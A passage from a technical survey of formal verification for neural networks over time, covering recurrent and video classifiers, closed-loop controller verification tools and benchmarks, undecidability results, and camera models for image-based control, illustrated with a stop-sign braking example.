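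According to the NNV documentation page *Supported Architectures & Layers*, by VeriVITAL, NNV computes one star set per time step for recurrent networks. Because a star set keeps its factors when it passes through a weighted sum, the set for the network's memory still shows how that memory depends on earlier frames. Each new frame adds factors, so the sets become more complicated as the sequence gets longer. If the sequence length can vary, NNV computes the result for every length in a range, which must be finite, and takes the union of the results.

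Faster methods replace each unstable neuron by straight lines, and a recurrent network's memory carries the resulting error into later frames. Suppose the lines add an error of 0.05 per frame. If each update multiplies the accumulated error by 0.8, the total never exceeds 0.25. If it multiplies the error by 1.2, the total reaches 1.3 after ten frames and 59 after thirty. A verifier may calculate a factor above 1 even for a memory whose true values stay small, for the same reason that boxes grow around a rotating set. The error added per frame also grows as the ranges widen, as in any deep network.

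### Splitting a few memory cells

One remedy is to split unstable neurons into cases, as verifiers of image classifiers do. Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, split only a few carefully chosen ones. They give an example with invented figures for a network that runs for two steps and has one unstable memory cell in each. The bounds put the score of the right class at 0.18 or more and the score of its closest rival at 0.21 or less, so the proof fails. The verifier then splits the cell in the first step, because its error also affects the second step. The bounds become 0.23 and 0.19 in one case, and 0.27 and 0.17 in the other. The right class scores higher in both cases, so the proof succeeds without splitting the second cell.

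In a larger network, Lin and Hong rank the unstable cells with SHAP, which estimates how much each cell contributed to the score. They split the top five from the earliest time step to the latest, recalculating the bounds for all later steps after each split. Splitting on five cells requires at most 31 splits.

They tested this on CIFAR-10 photographs cut into sequences and on pen strokes of handwritten digits. For each of 50 sequences, they increased the permitted change per step from 0.005 in increments of 0.001 until the verifier failed without splitting. They then tried splitting with the same permitted change. The table shows how many of the 50 failures splitting turned into proofs, for networks with 64 memory cells.

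| Sequences | Steps | ReLU | Tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 8 | 32 | 30 |
| Photographs | 12 | 26 | 15 |
| Photographs | 24 | 12 | 11 |
| Photographs | 32 | 12 | 4 |
| Pen strokes | 30 | 10 | 9 |
| Pen strokes | 35 | 6 | 4 |
| Pen strokes | 40 | 7 | 2 |
| Pen strokes | 45 | 3 | 6 |

Splitting clearly helps on short sequences, but its benefit shrinks as they get longer. Lin and Hong explain that error builds up with each step, so a fixed number of splits removes a smaller share of it in a longer sequence. A success in the table may add only 0.001 to the radius that the verifier can prove.

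LSTMs are harder to verify because each time step adds four gates, each with its own approximation. At seven steps, splitting produced proofs for between 8 and 15 of 50 cases that had failed without it, depending on memory size. Lin and Hong did not test longer sequences. Seven frames from the stop-sign car's camera cover 0.7 seconds. Each step in these experiments is also much smaller than a camera frame. A CIFAR-10 photograph cut into 32 steps has 96 numbers per step, while a frame has 921,600.

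### A bound that holds after every frame

The one-number memory can be verified without unrolling. Suppose every frame with a visible sign scores at least 0.8. The memory is then at least 0.6 after the first such frame and at least 1.08 after the second. Whenever it is at least 1, the next value is at least 0.8 × 1 + 0.8 − 0.2 = 1.4. So from the second frame on, the component reports the sign for as long as it stays in view. This proves that the report is timely and does not flicker, for any number of frames.

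A similar bound rules out false reports. If frames without a sign never score above 0.3, a memory of at most 0.5 stays at or below 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.5. The memory starts at 0, so it never reaches 1 on a road without signs.

These bounds are invariants, like the braking condition in the KeYmaera X proof for the stop-sign car. In 2020, Jacoby, Barrett and Katz presented a method that searches for such invariants automatically. For each memory cell, it generates candidate lower and upper bounds, which may change linearly with the frame number, and uses a verifier for ordinary networks to check that one update preserves them. It then treats the memory as an extra input that may take any value between its bounds. The resulting query is about as large as a single step, however long the sequence is. The method loses precision because the bounds may allow combinations of values that the memory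 never takes.

No method can find a suitable invariant for every recurrent network that has one and also recognise every network that has none. Siegelmann and Sontag proved in the 1990s that recurrent networks with rational weights can simulate any computer program. A verifier that could always tell whether an output ever becomes positive would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The theorem assumes exact numbers of unlimited length. On a real chip, 64 memory cells of 32 bits have 2²⁰⁴⁸ possible states. Because that number is finite, the question is decidable in principle, but there are too many states to check one by one.

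For a vision system, the assumption about the scores is probably a greater obstacle than undecidability. The invariant proves that the sign never flickers, assuming the image network gives every visible sign a score of at least 0.8. Proving this assumption would require a description of all images with a visible sign, which verifiers of image classifiers also lack.

### Changing the motion in a video

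*Robustness Guarantees for Deep Neural Networks on Videos* (Wu and Kwiatkowska, 2019) presents the first verification method for video classifiers that Tumlin and colleagues know of. The networks it verifies use convolutions to process each frame and a recurrent part to combine the frames. The method changes the optical flow, which describes how far the image content at each pixel appears to move between one frame and the next, rather than the brightness of individual pixels. The network then processes a new video with the changed flow.

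Wu and Kwiatkowska look for the maximum safe radius, the distance from the original flow to the nearest one that changes the label. There are infinitely many possible flows, so they search a grid of them. The grid works because the network's scores are Lipschitz continuous, which means that changing the input by a distance d changes a score by at most L·d, where L is that score's Lipschitz constant. Suppose the correct class scores 0.5 higher than the next-highest class, and both scores have a constant of 10. The gap can then shrink by at most 20·d, so the label cannot change if d is less than 0.025. Checking one grid point therefore also covers the flows within that distance of it.

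A finer grid gives a more accurate result. For example, when distance is the largest change to any value, if neighbouring grid points differ by 0.1 pixels of motion and the nearest flow on the grid that changes the label is 0.5 pixels away, the true safe radius is between 0.45 and 0.5 pixels.

Wu and Kwiatkowska treat the search as a cooperative game in which one player chooses a pair of frames and the other chooses which parts of the flow between them to change. A gradient search lowers the upper bound on the safe radius while a second search raises the lower bound, so stopping at any time still gives a valid range for the grid result.

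However, the Lipschitz constants limit the effect of changes to the video, while the grid consists of changes to the flow. How these changes relate depends on the method that calculates the flow, and Wu and Kwiatkowska do not specify this relation. Without it, a user cannot tell whether a grid is fine enough for the guarantee to hold.

Changes in motion still seem closer to what happens on a road than independent noise on every pixel. In *Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder Optimisation*, Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio check whether networks are robust to geometric changes, such as rotating an image. They turn a search over several parameters into a search along a single curve that fills the parameter space. Varghese, Wicker and Lomuscio (2026) say in *Hybrid Robustness Verification for Spatio-Temporal Neural Networks* that this method scales to 3D networks for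 video. Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio acknowledge that the search might in theory settle on a local minimum and wrongly report a network as robust.

### Star sets made of videos

*Robustness Verification of Video Classification Neural Networks* (Sasaki, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) presents VideoStar, which extends star sets from images to videos. In NNV, it is called VolumeStar and is also used for three-dimensional medical scans. The centre and generators of a VideoStar are whole videos. The verifier computes 3D convolutions exactly, as it does ordinary ones. It approximates the ReLUs using bounds on each neuron, which it gets by solving two linear programs per neuron.

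Sasaki and colleagues tested VideoStar on 215 videos of German traffic signs with 16 frames each. Varghese and colleagues quote the results:

| Change per pixel value | Videos verified | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 91.16% | 222 s |
| 2/255 | 74.88% | 460 s |
| 3/255 | 57.21% | 1,044 s |

The percentages correspond to 196, 161 and 123 videos. The proofs are sound and apply to networks that process several frames together, which no tool could verify this way when Fulton and colleagues wrote in 2019. But a proof took minutes, while sixteen frames from the stop-sign car's camera last 1.6 seconds.

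Each traffic-sign video is also made from a single photograph rather than recorded on a drive. Varghese and colleagues describe repeating the photograph with small shifts and distortions that imitate a moving camera. The sign doesn't grow as it would during an approach, and nothing passes in front of it.

Tumlin and colleagues tested the version in NNV on ten videos of handwritten digits, each four frames long. At each of the same three radii, it verified seven videos, in 35 to 38 seconds on average, and returned "unknown" for the other three videos. They say the number of frames and the image size limit what it can handle, because both increase the number of generators.

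### The same change in every frame

Verifiers usually let every pixel change independently in every frame. Varghese and colleagues argue that this is unrealistic for video because real disturbances tend to persist from one frame to the next. Their method, spatio-temporal bound propagation, lets the user group pixel values that must change by the same amount.

Tying the changes across frames has a large effect on filters that compare frames. For example, a neuron in the first layer might subtract a pixel's brightness in one frame from its brightness in the next. If the two values can change independently by up to ε, the result can change by up to 2ε. If they must change by the same amount, the result stays the same.

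In general, a neuron in the first layer computes a weighted sum z of pixel values. Let α_r be the sum of its weights for the pixel values in group r, and let ε_r be the largest permitted change for that group. Then

z_original − Σ ε_r·|α_r| ≤ z ≤ z_original + Σ ε_r·|α_r|.

For example, a filter might give one pixel the weights 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2 in three successive frames. Without ties, each weight is its own group and z can change by up to (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2)ε = ε. If the pixel's three values are tied, z can change by at most |0.5 − 0.3 + 0.2|ε = 0.4ε.

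The bounds are exact for each neuron because z is linear and every group can take its worst value regardless of the others, but they are not exact for the layer as a whole because neurons that depend on the same pixels can't all reach their extremes at once. Tying tightens the bounds only when a group contains weights of opposite sign. The values are no longer tied after the first ReLU, so the formula gives no further benefit in later layers.

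Varghese and colleagues continue from the first layer in one of three ways. They can use intervals or a Lipschitz bound for the rest of the network, both of which are sound, or they can sample points and compute the network's outputs for them.

The driving experiment uses recordings from the company Udacity. The network receives 30 frames and predicts which of three classes the steering angle falls into. It is right on 84.24% of the 1,123 test clips. The table shows, for each sound method, the percentage of clips on which the network is right and the method proves it robust.

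| Method | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals throughout | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70.0 |
| CROWN combined with intervals | 0 | 0 | 5.6 | 84.2 |
| Tied changes, then Lipschitz bound | 0 | 0 | 74.3 | 84.2 |
| The same, with changes only in patches | 7.2 | 84.2 | 84.2 | 84.2 |

At ε = 0.001, the new method verifies most of the clips and the older methods verify almost none, in about 0.2 seconds per clip. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that radius is a quarter of one brightness step. Restricting the changes to patches makes verification possible at ε = 0.01, or two and a half steps. The table omits the full CROWN method because it ran out of memory even on a toy network for five frames of 8 × 8 pixels.

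It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from tying. On a network for digit videos, Varghese and colleagues found that using the first-layer formula followed by intervals made the ranges only about 1.2 times narrower than intervals alone. The Lipschitz bound therefore probably accounts for most of the gain over intervals. The results also cover fewer videos than a successful interval proof would, because independent pixel changes include every tied change. A proof for tied changes is therefore the weaker statement, although Varghese and colleagues at one point describe tied changes as the stronger threat.

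Varghese and colleagues also shrank the frames in their clips from 640 × 480 pixels to just 32 × 32. In the stop-sign example, a sign 75 centimetres wide and 40 metres away is 13 pixels wide in the full image and less than one pixel wide after shrinking. A network may be able to predict steering at this resolution, but it could hardly recognise the sign in time.

Varghese and colleagues motivate tied changes with stickers on road signs. But tying the same pixel position in every frame suits a fixed pattern of sensor noise better than a sticker, which moves across the image and grows as the car approaches. The formula would also allow ties between different positions, so a user could model a sticker that moves by whole pixels and keeps its size.

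### A comparison between proof and sampling

Varghese and colleagues also compare their method with VideoStar on traffic-sign videos, using the variant that samples points. They report 99.98%, 93.1% and 91.2% at the three radii, in 0.10 to 0.17 seconds per video, more than a thousand times faster than VideoStar. However, these figures don't mean the same thing as VideoStar's.

This variant encloses the ranges from the first layer in an ellipsoid, samples points on its surface, runs the rest of the network on each point, and records the lowest and highest outputs. An experiment on digit videos used 75 points per video. Varghese and colleagues state that a finite sample gives only an estimate and that this variant is not strictly sound.

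They also state a theorem that the method would be sound if the samples accounted for the network's outputs on the entire surface. That does not hold either, because a network can reach its highest output inside the ellipsoid. For instance, two ReLUs can compute −|z|, which is −1 at z = −1 and z = 1 but 0 halfway between them, so checking only those two points misses the maximum. Sampling more points on the surface would not fix this.

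The two teams also used different hardware and different networks, with reported accuracies of 71.23% and 87.5%. The 99.98% figure cannot be a share of 215 videos, because a single failure would reduce it to 99.5%. The comparison leaves out the two sound variants, so it doesn't show whether spatio-temporal bound propagation can prove more about these videos than VideoStar can.

### From one clip to a drive

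A certificate for a clip guarantees that small changes to the clip will not alter its label. During a drive, a network with a 30-frame window produces a new label after every frame, and each window shares 29 frames with the one before. If a verifier certified every window of a recorded approach to the stop sign, no permitted change to the recording would alter any label. If the original labels met the car's deadline, the labels of every permitted version would meet it too.

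This would prove a temporal property for infinitely many videos, but all of them would be near-copies of one drive. Certificates for single images could do the same for an image classifier. As with single images, two neighbouring windows could have certificates for different labels, even though they share 29 frames.

With a recurrent network, a verifier could also check a deadline directly. The satisfaction margin of "eventually within 28 frames" is the largest of the 28 margins for the individual frames. A network can compute the larger of two numbers a and b as a + ReLU(b − a), so a few extra layers on the unrolled network would output the margin of the whole formula. The verifier would then only have to show that this output stays positive. The same method works for "always" and "until" if they have an end time. Lin and Hong mention properties of events and classifiers that run continuously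 as future work.

Unrolling does not work for a property with no end time, such as "report the sign until the car has passed it". Verifying such a property for a recurrent network would require an invariant and a guarantee about every frame that might arrive. For a network that takes a fixed window of frames, the verifier would have to consider every clip that can occur on any approach, but the sets in these experiments contain only slight variations of existing clips.

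The networks in the video experiments also output one label for the whole clip. If two cyclists cross paths, the label "cyclist" can stay correct even while the car's software mixes up the two. The tracker that has to distinguish them usually runs as separate software after the network, and none of these proofs include it.

The car's own motion creates another difficulty. A car that approaches the sign at 9 m/s instead of 10 is two metres further away after two seconds, and the sign in its image is 24 pixels wide instead of 26. This difference changes pixels along the sign's edges by far more than any radius in these experiments, so the slower approach needs its own certificate, as does every other speed and position in the lane. A recording also fixes all its frames in advance, while on the road they depend on how the car reacted to the network's earlier outputs.

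## Neural networks inside the verified loop, and what a camera changes

A verifier has to analyze the network and the car together to take the car's reactions into account. Several tools can do this if the network receives position, speed and similar quantities directly as numbers. The first appeared in 2018, before the workshop paper in which Fulton and colleagues raised their complaint about networks that process images.

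### A network rewritten as a hybrid system

*Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) turns a neural network into a hybrid system, which an existing verifier such as Flow* can then analyse. The method works for networks whose neurons use the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, or the similar tanh.

The trick relies on the fact that the slope of the sigmoid depends only on its value: σ′ = σ(1 − σ). For a neuron with input z, let g(t) = σ(t·z). Then

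g(0) = 0.5,  g′ = z·g·(1 − g),  g(1) = σ(z).

So the verifier can find the neuron's output by starting at 0.5 and following a differential equation for one unit of time. For z = 2, g rises from 0.5 to 0.88. This unit of time is artificial and is unrelated to the time in which the car moves.

Each layer of the network becomes a mode, and each neuron needs two variables, one for z and one for g. When the clock reaches 1, the system switches to the next mode. The reset computes the next layer's inputs from the values of g, then sets every g back to 0.5 and the clock back to 0. A network with L layers of N neurons becomes a hybrid system with L + 1 modes and 2N variables, plus a clock and the output. This system and a hybrid model of the car are then combined into one larger hybrid system.

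Ivanov and colleagues tried this on Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a weak car has to roll back up one hill to gain enough momentum for the other. Their network reads the car's position and speed and has two hidden layers of 16 neurons. By convention, a network has solved the task if its reward averages at least 90 over 100 random starts. Verisig proved a reward of at least 90 for every starting position from −0.59 to −0.4. The team split this range into 12 pieces, which took between 8 and 24 minutes each. The proof failed for the remaining piece, from −0.6 to −0.59, and a car that starts at −0.6 earns only 88, a failure that the usual average can hide.

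Verisig's running time grew only linearly with the number of layers, but layer width is a problem for images. According to Ivanov and colleagues, Flow* can handle a few hundred neurons per layer. A single filter that keeps the resolution of a 32 × 32 image already produces 1,024 neurons.

### Alternating between network and machine

Other tools keep separate methods for the network and the machine and alternate between them. NNV, the tool that uses star sets, works like this, as Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *NNV*, explain:

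1. Start from the set of states the machine can be in when the network makes a decision.
2. Pass this set through the network to get all the actions it might choose.
3. Use the equations of motion to calculate all states that these actions can lead to by the next decision. For nonlinear equations, NNV uses CORA's zonotopes here.
4. Repeat from the new set.

The verifier can lose a lot of precision between steps 2 and 3 if it doesn't track which state led to which action. Suppose that x lies between −1 and 1, the network outputs u = −x/2, and the next state is x + u. The true range of x halves at every step, so after ten steps x is within 0.001 of zero. If the verifier only stores separate ranges, −1 to 1 for x and −0.5 to 0.5 for u, it has to allow for x = 1 together with u = 0.5. Its computed range for x then grows by half at every step, to almost ±58 after ten. Star sets avoid this when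 the equations of motion are linear, because they express the state and the action in terms of the same factors.

Tran and colleagues tested NNV on an adaptive cruise control network with five layers of 20 neurons. The car in front brakes suddenly, and for the next five seconds the distance to it must stay above 10 metres plus 1.4 times the follower's speed. With linear equations of motion, NNV proved this when the front car's initial speed was 29 to 30 m/s, and found violations when it was below 27 m/s.

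Tran and colleagues then added a small friction term to the equations. At 30 m/s it changes the acceleration by less than 0.05 m/s², but with it the system was unsafe in every case they tried. They call this surprising and point out that the network had been trained on the linear model. The second model also differs from the first in treating time as continuous, so friction may not be the only cause. Either way, an engineer could have learned little from the proof for the first model about a car that differs from it only slightly.

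### What the competition's networks receive

CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax, JuliaReach and NNV took part in ARCH-COMP's 2025 category for neural controllers, which had 12 benchmarks (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*). The networks in these benchmarks receive between 2 and 12 numbers, which are physical quantities or simple functions of them, and none of the benchmarks uses images. The table shows some of CORA's results.

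| Benchmark | State variables | Network inputs | CORA's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 | 2 | proved in 4 s |
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 | proved in 3 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 12 | proved in 30 s |
| Airplane | 12 | 12 | violation found in 3 s |
| Robot navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 4 | proved in 423 s |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 4 | 4 | proved in 2 s |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 5 | proved in 241 s for a smaller starting set |
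| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 4 | unknown after 100 s |

CORA reached a verdict on 21 of its 23 instances. The two navigation networks have the same size and task, but the second was trained on sets of states instead of single states. CORA had to split the starting set repeatedly to verify the first network, and it verified the second in about a two-hundredth of the time. The docking benchmark shows that even four state variables can be too many. Its simulated runs look stable, but Manzanas Lopez and colleagues report that the reachable set CORA computes "explodes over time".

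*ARCH26* (2026), the workshop's collection of abstracts, reports that four tools, including CORA and CROWN-Reach, took part in the 2026 edition, which again had 12 benchmarks.

### A temporal formula as extra layers

Most of these benchmarks test whether the machine avoids a bad region or reaches a good one. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to the Verification of Temporal Logic Properties* (Hashemi, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) can handle any STL formula with a finite time horizon. It converts the formula, without training, into a neural network that takes a run as input and outputs the run's satisfaction margin.

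As in the deadline check for a recurrent network, extra layers of ReLUs calculate the margin's minimums and maximums. They compare the values in pairs, then compare the results in pairs, and so on, which takes five rounds for 28 values. The network's depth therefore grows logarithmically with the length of the run and linearly with the size of the formula.

A second network calculates the run. It has one block per time step, and each block copies all earlier states and uses the controller and the equations of motion to add the next one. If the controller uses ReLUs and the equations are linear or are themselves a ReLU network, the two networks together form one large ReLU network that maps the starting state to the margin. A verifier for ordinary networks can then prove the formula for a whole set of starting states by showing that the margin is positive on that set. With exact star sets,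 the verifier always either proves the formula or finds a violation, if the computation finishes.

For other controllers and plants, Hashemi and colleagues use a Lipschitz constant, as Wu and Kwiatkowska do for videos, to extend the result at each sampled starting state to nearby states. Both methods cover only the moments when the controller computes an output, not the time in between.

StarV, another tool based on star sets, adds probabilities to them and calculates how likely a run is to satisfy a temporal formula.

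### No end time, no general algorithm

Schilling and Zimmermann, in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, prove that without a time limit, no algorithm can decide for every loop with a ReLU controller whether it ever reaches a given set of states. The problem is undecidable even for a network with three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers, a single starting state, and a plant whose next state is simply the network's output.

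As in the older proof for recurrent networks, the network runs a program. The program has numbered lines and two counters, and each line either adds one to a counter, subtracts one from it, or jumps to another line if it is zero. The network receives the current line number p and the two counters, and outputs their next values. To find out whether the program is at line 7, say, it can calculate

y = ReLU(p − 6),  a = ReLU(y − 2·ReLU(y − 1)).

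For whole numbers p, a is 1 if p = 7 and 0 otherwise. If line 7 is "add one to the first counter", the network adds a to that counter and to the line number p, which changes nothing when the program is at any other line. The loop repeats this step for as long as the program runs, so a verifier that could always tell whether p ever reaches the last line would again solve the halting problem, the question of whether a program ever stops.

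The theorem depends on unlimited repetition and unbounded counters. All the requirements in the 2025 competition have an end time, and the stop-sign car has a deadline. For a ReLU network and linear equations of motion, an exact method can in principle settle any question about a fixed number of steps. As with recurrent networks, an invariant can still prove a property that has no end time for a particular system.

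Schilling and Zimmermann also prove a positive result for a class of plants that includes those switching between several linear maps. For these plants, a program can eventually find every violation, but it may search forever if the system is safe. Three inputs are enough to make the problem undecidable, so the difficulty does not depend on images.

### One step of the loop with a camera

To see what changes with a camera, it helps to write down a single step. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) use an equation that, apart from a term for disturbances to the motion, looks like this:

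s′ = s + (F(s) + B·u(h(s, ξ)))·δ

Here s is the current state and s′ the next one, δ is the step length, and F(s) is how fast the state would change without control input. The camera h turns the state into an image, which also depends on conditions ξ such as lighting and weather. The controller u, including its perception network, turns the image into an action, and B describes how the action affects the state. If the network receives the state directly, h(s, ξ) is s, and the tools described above apply.

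One of their examples is a car that has to stop before an obstacle. Its state consists of the distance d and the speed v, and it makes a decision every 0.05 seconds:

d′ = d − 0.05·v
v′ = v − 0.05·(2.53 + 5.40·u)

The braking command u is between 0 and 1. If the car is 20 metres away at 10 m/s and brakes at half strength, it will be 19.5 metres away at 9.74 m/s one step later. Two lines of arithmetic define F and B, and although u is a neural network, all its parameters are known, so only h remains to be defined.

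Nobody has a formula for h. It would have to include the shape, surface and lighting of everything in view, and the behaviour of the lens and sensor. A camera or a simulator can produce h(s, ξ) for one state and one set of conditions at a time, but a verifier needs bounds that hold for all of them. Somebody also has to decide which conditions to include in ξ, and the proof won't cover any that are left out, such as stickers on signs.

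The equation also allows ξ to take a new value at every step, so a proof has to cover runs in which the weather changes from fog to sunshine and back within a tenth of a second. This is sound but pessimistic, and it matters for temporal properties because the worst conditions for the network can then occur in every frame, wherever the car is. An engineer can avoid this by adding the weather to the state and holding it constant, but this adds variables.

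Modeling the sign behind the truck takes even more variables. In the equation, u depends only on the current image, so if the controller keeps track of the sign, its memory must be added to the state, along with the truck's position. With 64 memory cells, the braking car's state grows from two variables to 66, not counting the truck's position. Fulton and colleagues gave 10 to 15 variables as typical for hybrid-system tools.

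### A small set of states, a large set of images

If somebody did supply h, the images would still be difficult to handle, partly because they contain so many values. Even a 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072, compared with two state variables for the braking car. Under fixed conditions, the images can vary only in as many ways as the state does, so if only the distance changes, the possible images form a curve in a space with 3,072 dimensions. This curve adds to the difficulty because it is very crooked, and simple shapes fit it badly.

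For example, as the stop-sign car drives from 10 metres away from the sign to 9, the sign's left edge moves about 20 pixels to the right in the camera image. In a single row, those 20 pixels change one after another from sign to background. There are 21 possible patterns, counting only positions where the edge falls exactly between two pixels. A verifier that stores a separate range for each pixel has to allow all 1,048,576 combinations of sign and background. Almost all of them are stripes that no sign could produce, and the network may give absurd answers for them.

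The verifier then gets a wide range of possible braking commands. In the obstacle example, if it cannot narrow down u at all for one second, the range of possible speeds grows by 5.4 m/s and the range of possible distances by about 2.6 metres. The larger set of states produces a larger set of images at the next step, which makes the verifier's bounds on the command even looser.

Splitting the state set into smaller pieces can break this cycle. Two state variables with 100 intervals each give 10,000 pieces, which is manageable, while splitting the ranges of 3,072 pixel values is infeasible. But to split states instead of pixels, the verifier must calculate which images belong to each piece, which again requires h.

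### Why a billion variables can be easier

The size of camera input does not seem to be the main problem for verification. In *Numerical Verification of Affine Systems with up to a Billion Dimensions*, which Fulton and colleagues mention, Bak, Tran and Johnson (2018) verified a system with over a thousand times as many variables as a camera frame has numbers.

An affine system follows x′ = Ax + b, where A is a known matrix and b is a constant vector. Leaving out b, the state at time t is e^(At)·x(0), where e^(At) is a matrix calculated from A. For a billion variables, this matrix would have 10¹⁸ entries, too many to store. But a typical property concerns only a few quantities, such as the temperature at one point of a block of metal. If a row of numbers c picks out that temperature as c·x, the verifier only has to compute the row c·e^(At) at each time step. Bak and colleagues calculate such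 projections by numerical simulation, using methods that are fast when each variable directly influences only a few others. Linear programming then checks whether any permitted starting state leads to a violation at that step. They reached a billion variables only "in the extreme case with sufficient problem structure".

Camera images lack that structure. No equation gives the next image from the current one, and the image isn't a linear function of the car's position. Averaging the images taken at 20 metres and 10 metres gives a double exposure with two faint signs, whereas a linear function would give the image from 15 metres. Even if both relationships were linear, the image would still pass through a network whose ReLUs are nonlinear and whose output can depend on every pixel.

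### When both labels are possible

The braking command in the obstacle example is a number, so a small error in the network's estimate usually changes it only a little. But a classifier can switch from "stop sign" to "no sign" between two almost identical images. If the set of images being verified includes images that get each label, the verifier has to continue with both labels.

Over the 28 frames before the stop-sign car's deadline, this allows up to 2²⁸ sequences of labels, or about 268 million. The control software determines how many of them the verifier has to follow. If the car starts braking at the first report and keeps braking, only the time of that report matters, so there are 29 cases, one for each frame and one for no report. If the car releases the brakes whenever the sign is not reported, every sequence could lead to a different final position.

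Discrete choices make verification harder even without a camera. In another experiment by Ivanov and colleagues, a network flies a drone by choosing one of eight actions at every step. Over 30 steps, that allows up to 8³⁰ paths, or about 10²⁷. Verisig still proved that the drone stays within 32 centimetres of its planned path, presumably because most sets of states led to only one action. The team had to divide the starting positions into 16 squares with sides of 2.5 centimetres, and each took between 11 and 59 minutes to verify. Ivanov and colleagues say this task was harder than Mountain Car because of the discrete outputs, not the larger number of state variables. They suggest skipping states the verifier has already checked, which would help when different paths reach the same states.

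One of the competition's benchmarks is similar. A collision-avoidance system gives the pilot one of nine instructions every second for ten seconds, which makes about 3.5 billion possible sequences. The pilot can also choose among several accelerations that comply with each instruction. For tools that cannot cover all these choices, the organisers allow the assumption that the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, or always the one that brings the aircraft closer together. CORA needed a custom algorithm to solve the benchmark under both assumptions. This result is weaker than a proof that covers every acceleration the pilot could choose.

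A verifier can limit the number of branches by merging sets of states, but this makes its analysis less precise. The stop-sign car poses a problem besides computing time, because one of the 268 million sequences consists of 28 misses, and in that sequence the car overruns the sign. If the verifier can't rule that sequence out, it has to return "unknown", even if the real network would never miss more than two frames in a row.

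A proof about one short stretch of road is enough to rule it out. At 10 m/s the car takes a picture every metre, so every approach includes a picture taken between 20 and 19 metres before the sign. If the network detects the sign in every picture the camera could take in that stretch, the car always starts braking in time, whatever the network outputs for the other pictures.

Proving that the label never flickers is harder. Somewhere on the approach, the network's output has to change from "no sign" to "stop sign", and near that point small differences between images can switch it back and forth. The property can hold only if the software also uses earlier frames, or if the requirement starts closer to the sign, where the output is stable. For any chosen stretch of road, the verifier needs a description of all the images the camera could take there, in all permitted light and weather.

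## Putting a model of the camera into the verified loop

One way to describe all the images a camera could take is to write a function that computes them. This camera model takes the state s, usually with a few extra numbers z for whatever else affects the picture, and returns an image. If the camera model is a neural network, engineers can feed its output into the perception network and treat the two as one network, with the image as a layer in the middle. The joined network takes only s and z as input, perhaps four numbers in all, so the tools for controllers that receive the state directly can analyse it. To cover the stretch from 20 to 19 metres before the stop sign, the verifier starts from that range of distances and calculates the images.

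The result can only be as good as the camera model. Some teams derive theirs from geometry, and others train it on pictures.

### A runway drawn from formulas

*NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) models the camera of an aircraft approaching a runway. The runway is represented by two lines, 40 metres apart and 3,000 metres long. The camera's image has 16 × 16 pixels, and a pixel is 1 if one of the lines passes through it and 0 otherwise.

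A pinhole camera model divides by distance, which a ReLU network cannot do exactly because it computes only piecewise linear functions. Santa Cruz and Shoukry avoid the division by describing the aircraft's state by where the ends of the runway lines appear in the image. A similar change of variables works for the stop sign. In a camera with a focal length of 700 pixels, a sign 75 centimetres wide appears w = 525/d pixels wide at a distance of d metres. With w as the state variable, drawing the sign takes no division, but a car that moves one metre per frame now follows w′ = 525w/(525 − w) instead of d′ = d − 1. This moves the division into the equations of motion, where verifiers have methods for nonlinear terms.

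The network must still compute which pixels a line crosses. A line crosses an edge of a pixel if the line's two ends lie on opposite sides of the edge and the edge's two ends lie on opposite sides of the line. Each condition compares the signs of two numbers a and b. They have the same sign exactly when |a + b| − |a| − |b| = 0, and |x| is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). For each line, the test takes 68 ReLUs per pixel, or about 35,000 for the whole picture. It would take 21 million per line for the stop-sign car's camera.

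These weights come from formulas, not training, so the network produces exactly the image given by the pinhole equations. To verify the landing, Santa Cruz and Shoukry divide the state space into 4,096 cubes. For each cube, they first calculate how much the controller's output can vary without allowing the aircraft to reach an unsafe state within 20 steps, or two seconds. An ordinary network verifier then checks that the joined network stays within this limit. The check took 76 seconds per cube on average, and at that rate all 4,096 cubes take about three and a half days.

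The method handles only straight lines and does not account for image noise, as its developers acknowledge. *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, a 2023 paper by Habeeb and colleagues, also starts from geometry. In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2025) judge that such models do not apply to complex scenes. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) also cites a later paper by Habeeb and colleagues on interval images, which give each pixel a range of values. These ranges are useful only for small sets of positions, because larger sets again allow the striped patterns that no sign could produce.

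### A runway learned from pictures

A real runway has skid marks and a dashed centre line, and the camera image depends on whether a dash or a gap lies ahead. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) to produce such images. A GAN consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns a state and some random numbers into an image, and the discriminator estimates whether an image is real. Training adjusts the generator until the discriminator can no longer distinguish its images from real ones.

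The aircraft in Katz and colleagues' example taxis at 5 m/s with a camera on its right wing. Its state consists of the distance p from the centre line and the heading error θ. The team took 10,000 pictures in a flight simulator, from the same 200 metres of runway, and reduced them to 8 × 16 grey pixels. Two random numbers, or latents, represent everything in the image that the state does not determine, such as the position of the centre-line dashes. The first image generator was too complicated for the verifier, so the team trained a smaller one to imitate it.

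The perception network estimates p and θ from the picture, and the steering angle is −0.74 times the first estimate minus 0.44 times the second. The verification then goes as follows:

1. Divide the state space into 128 × 128 cells.
2. For each cell, find the smallest and largest steering angle that the joined network can produce for any state in the cell and any permitted latents.
3. Use the equations of motion to list the cells that the aircraft could be in one step later.
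4. Follow these transitions from cell to cell.

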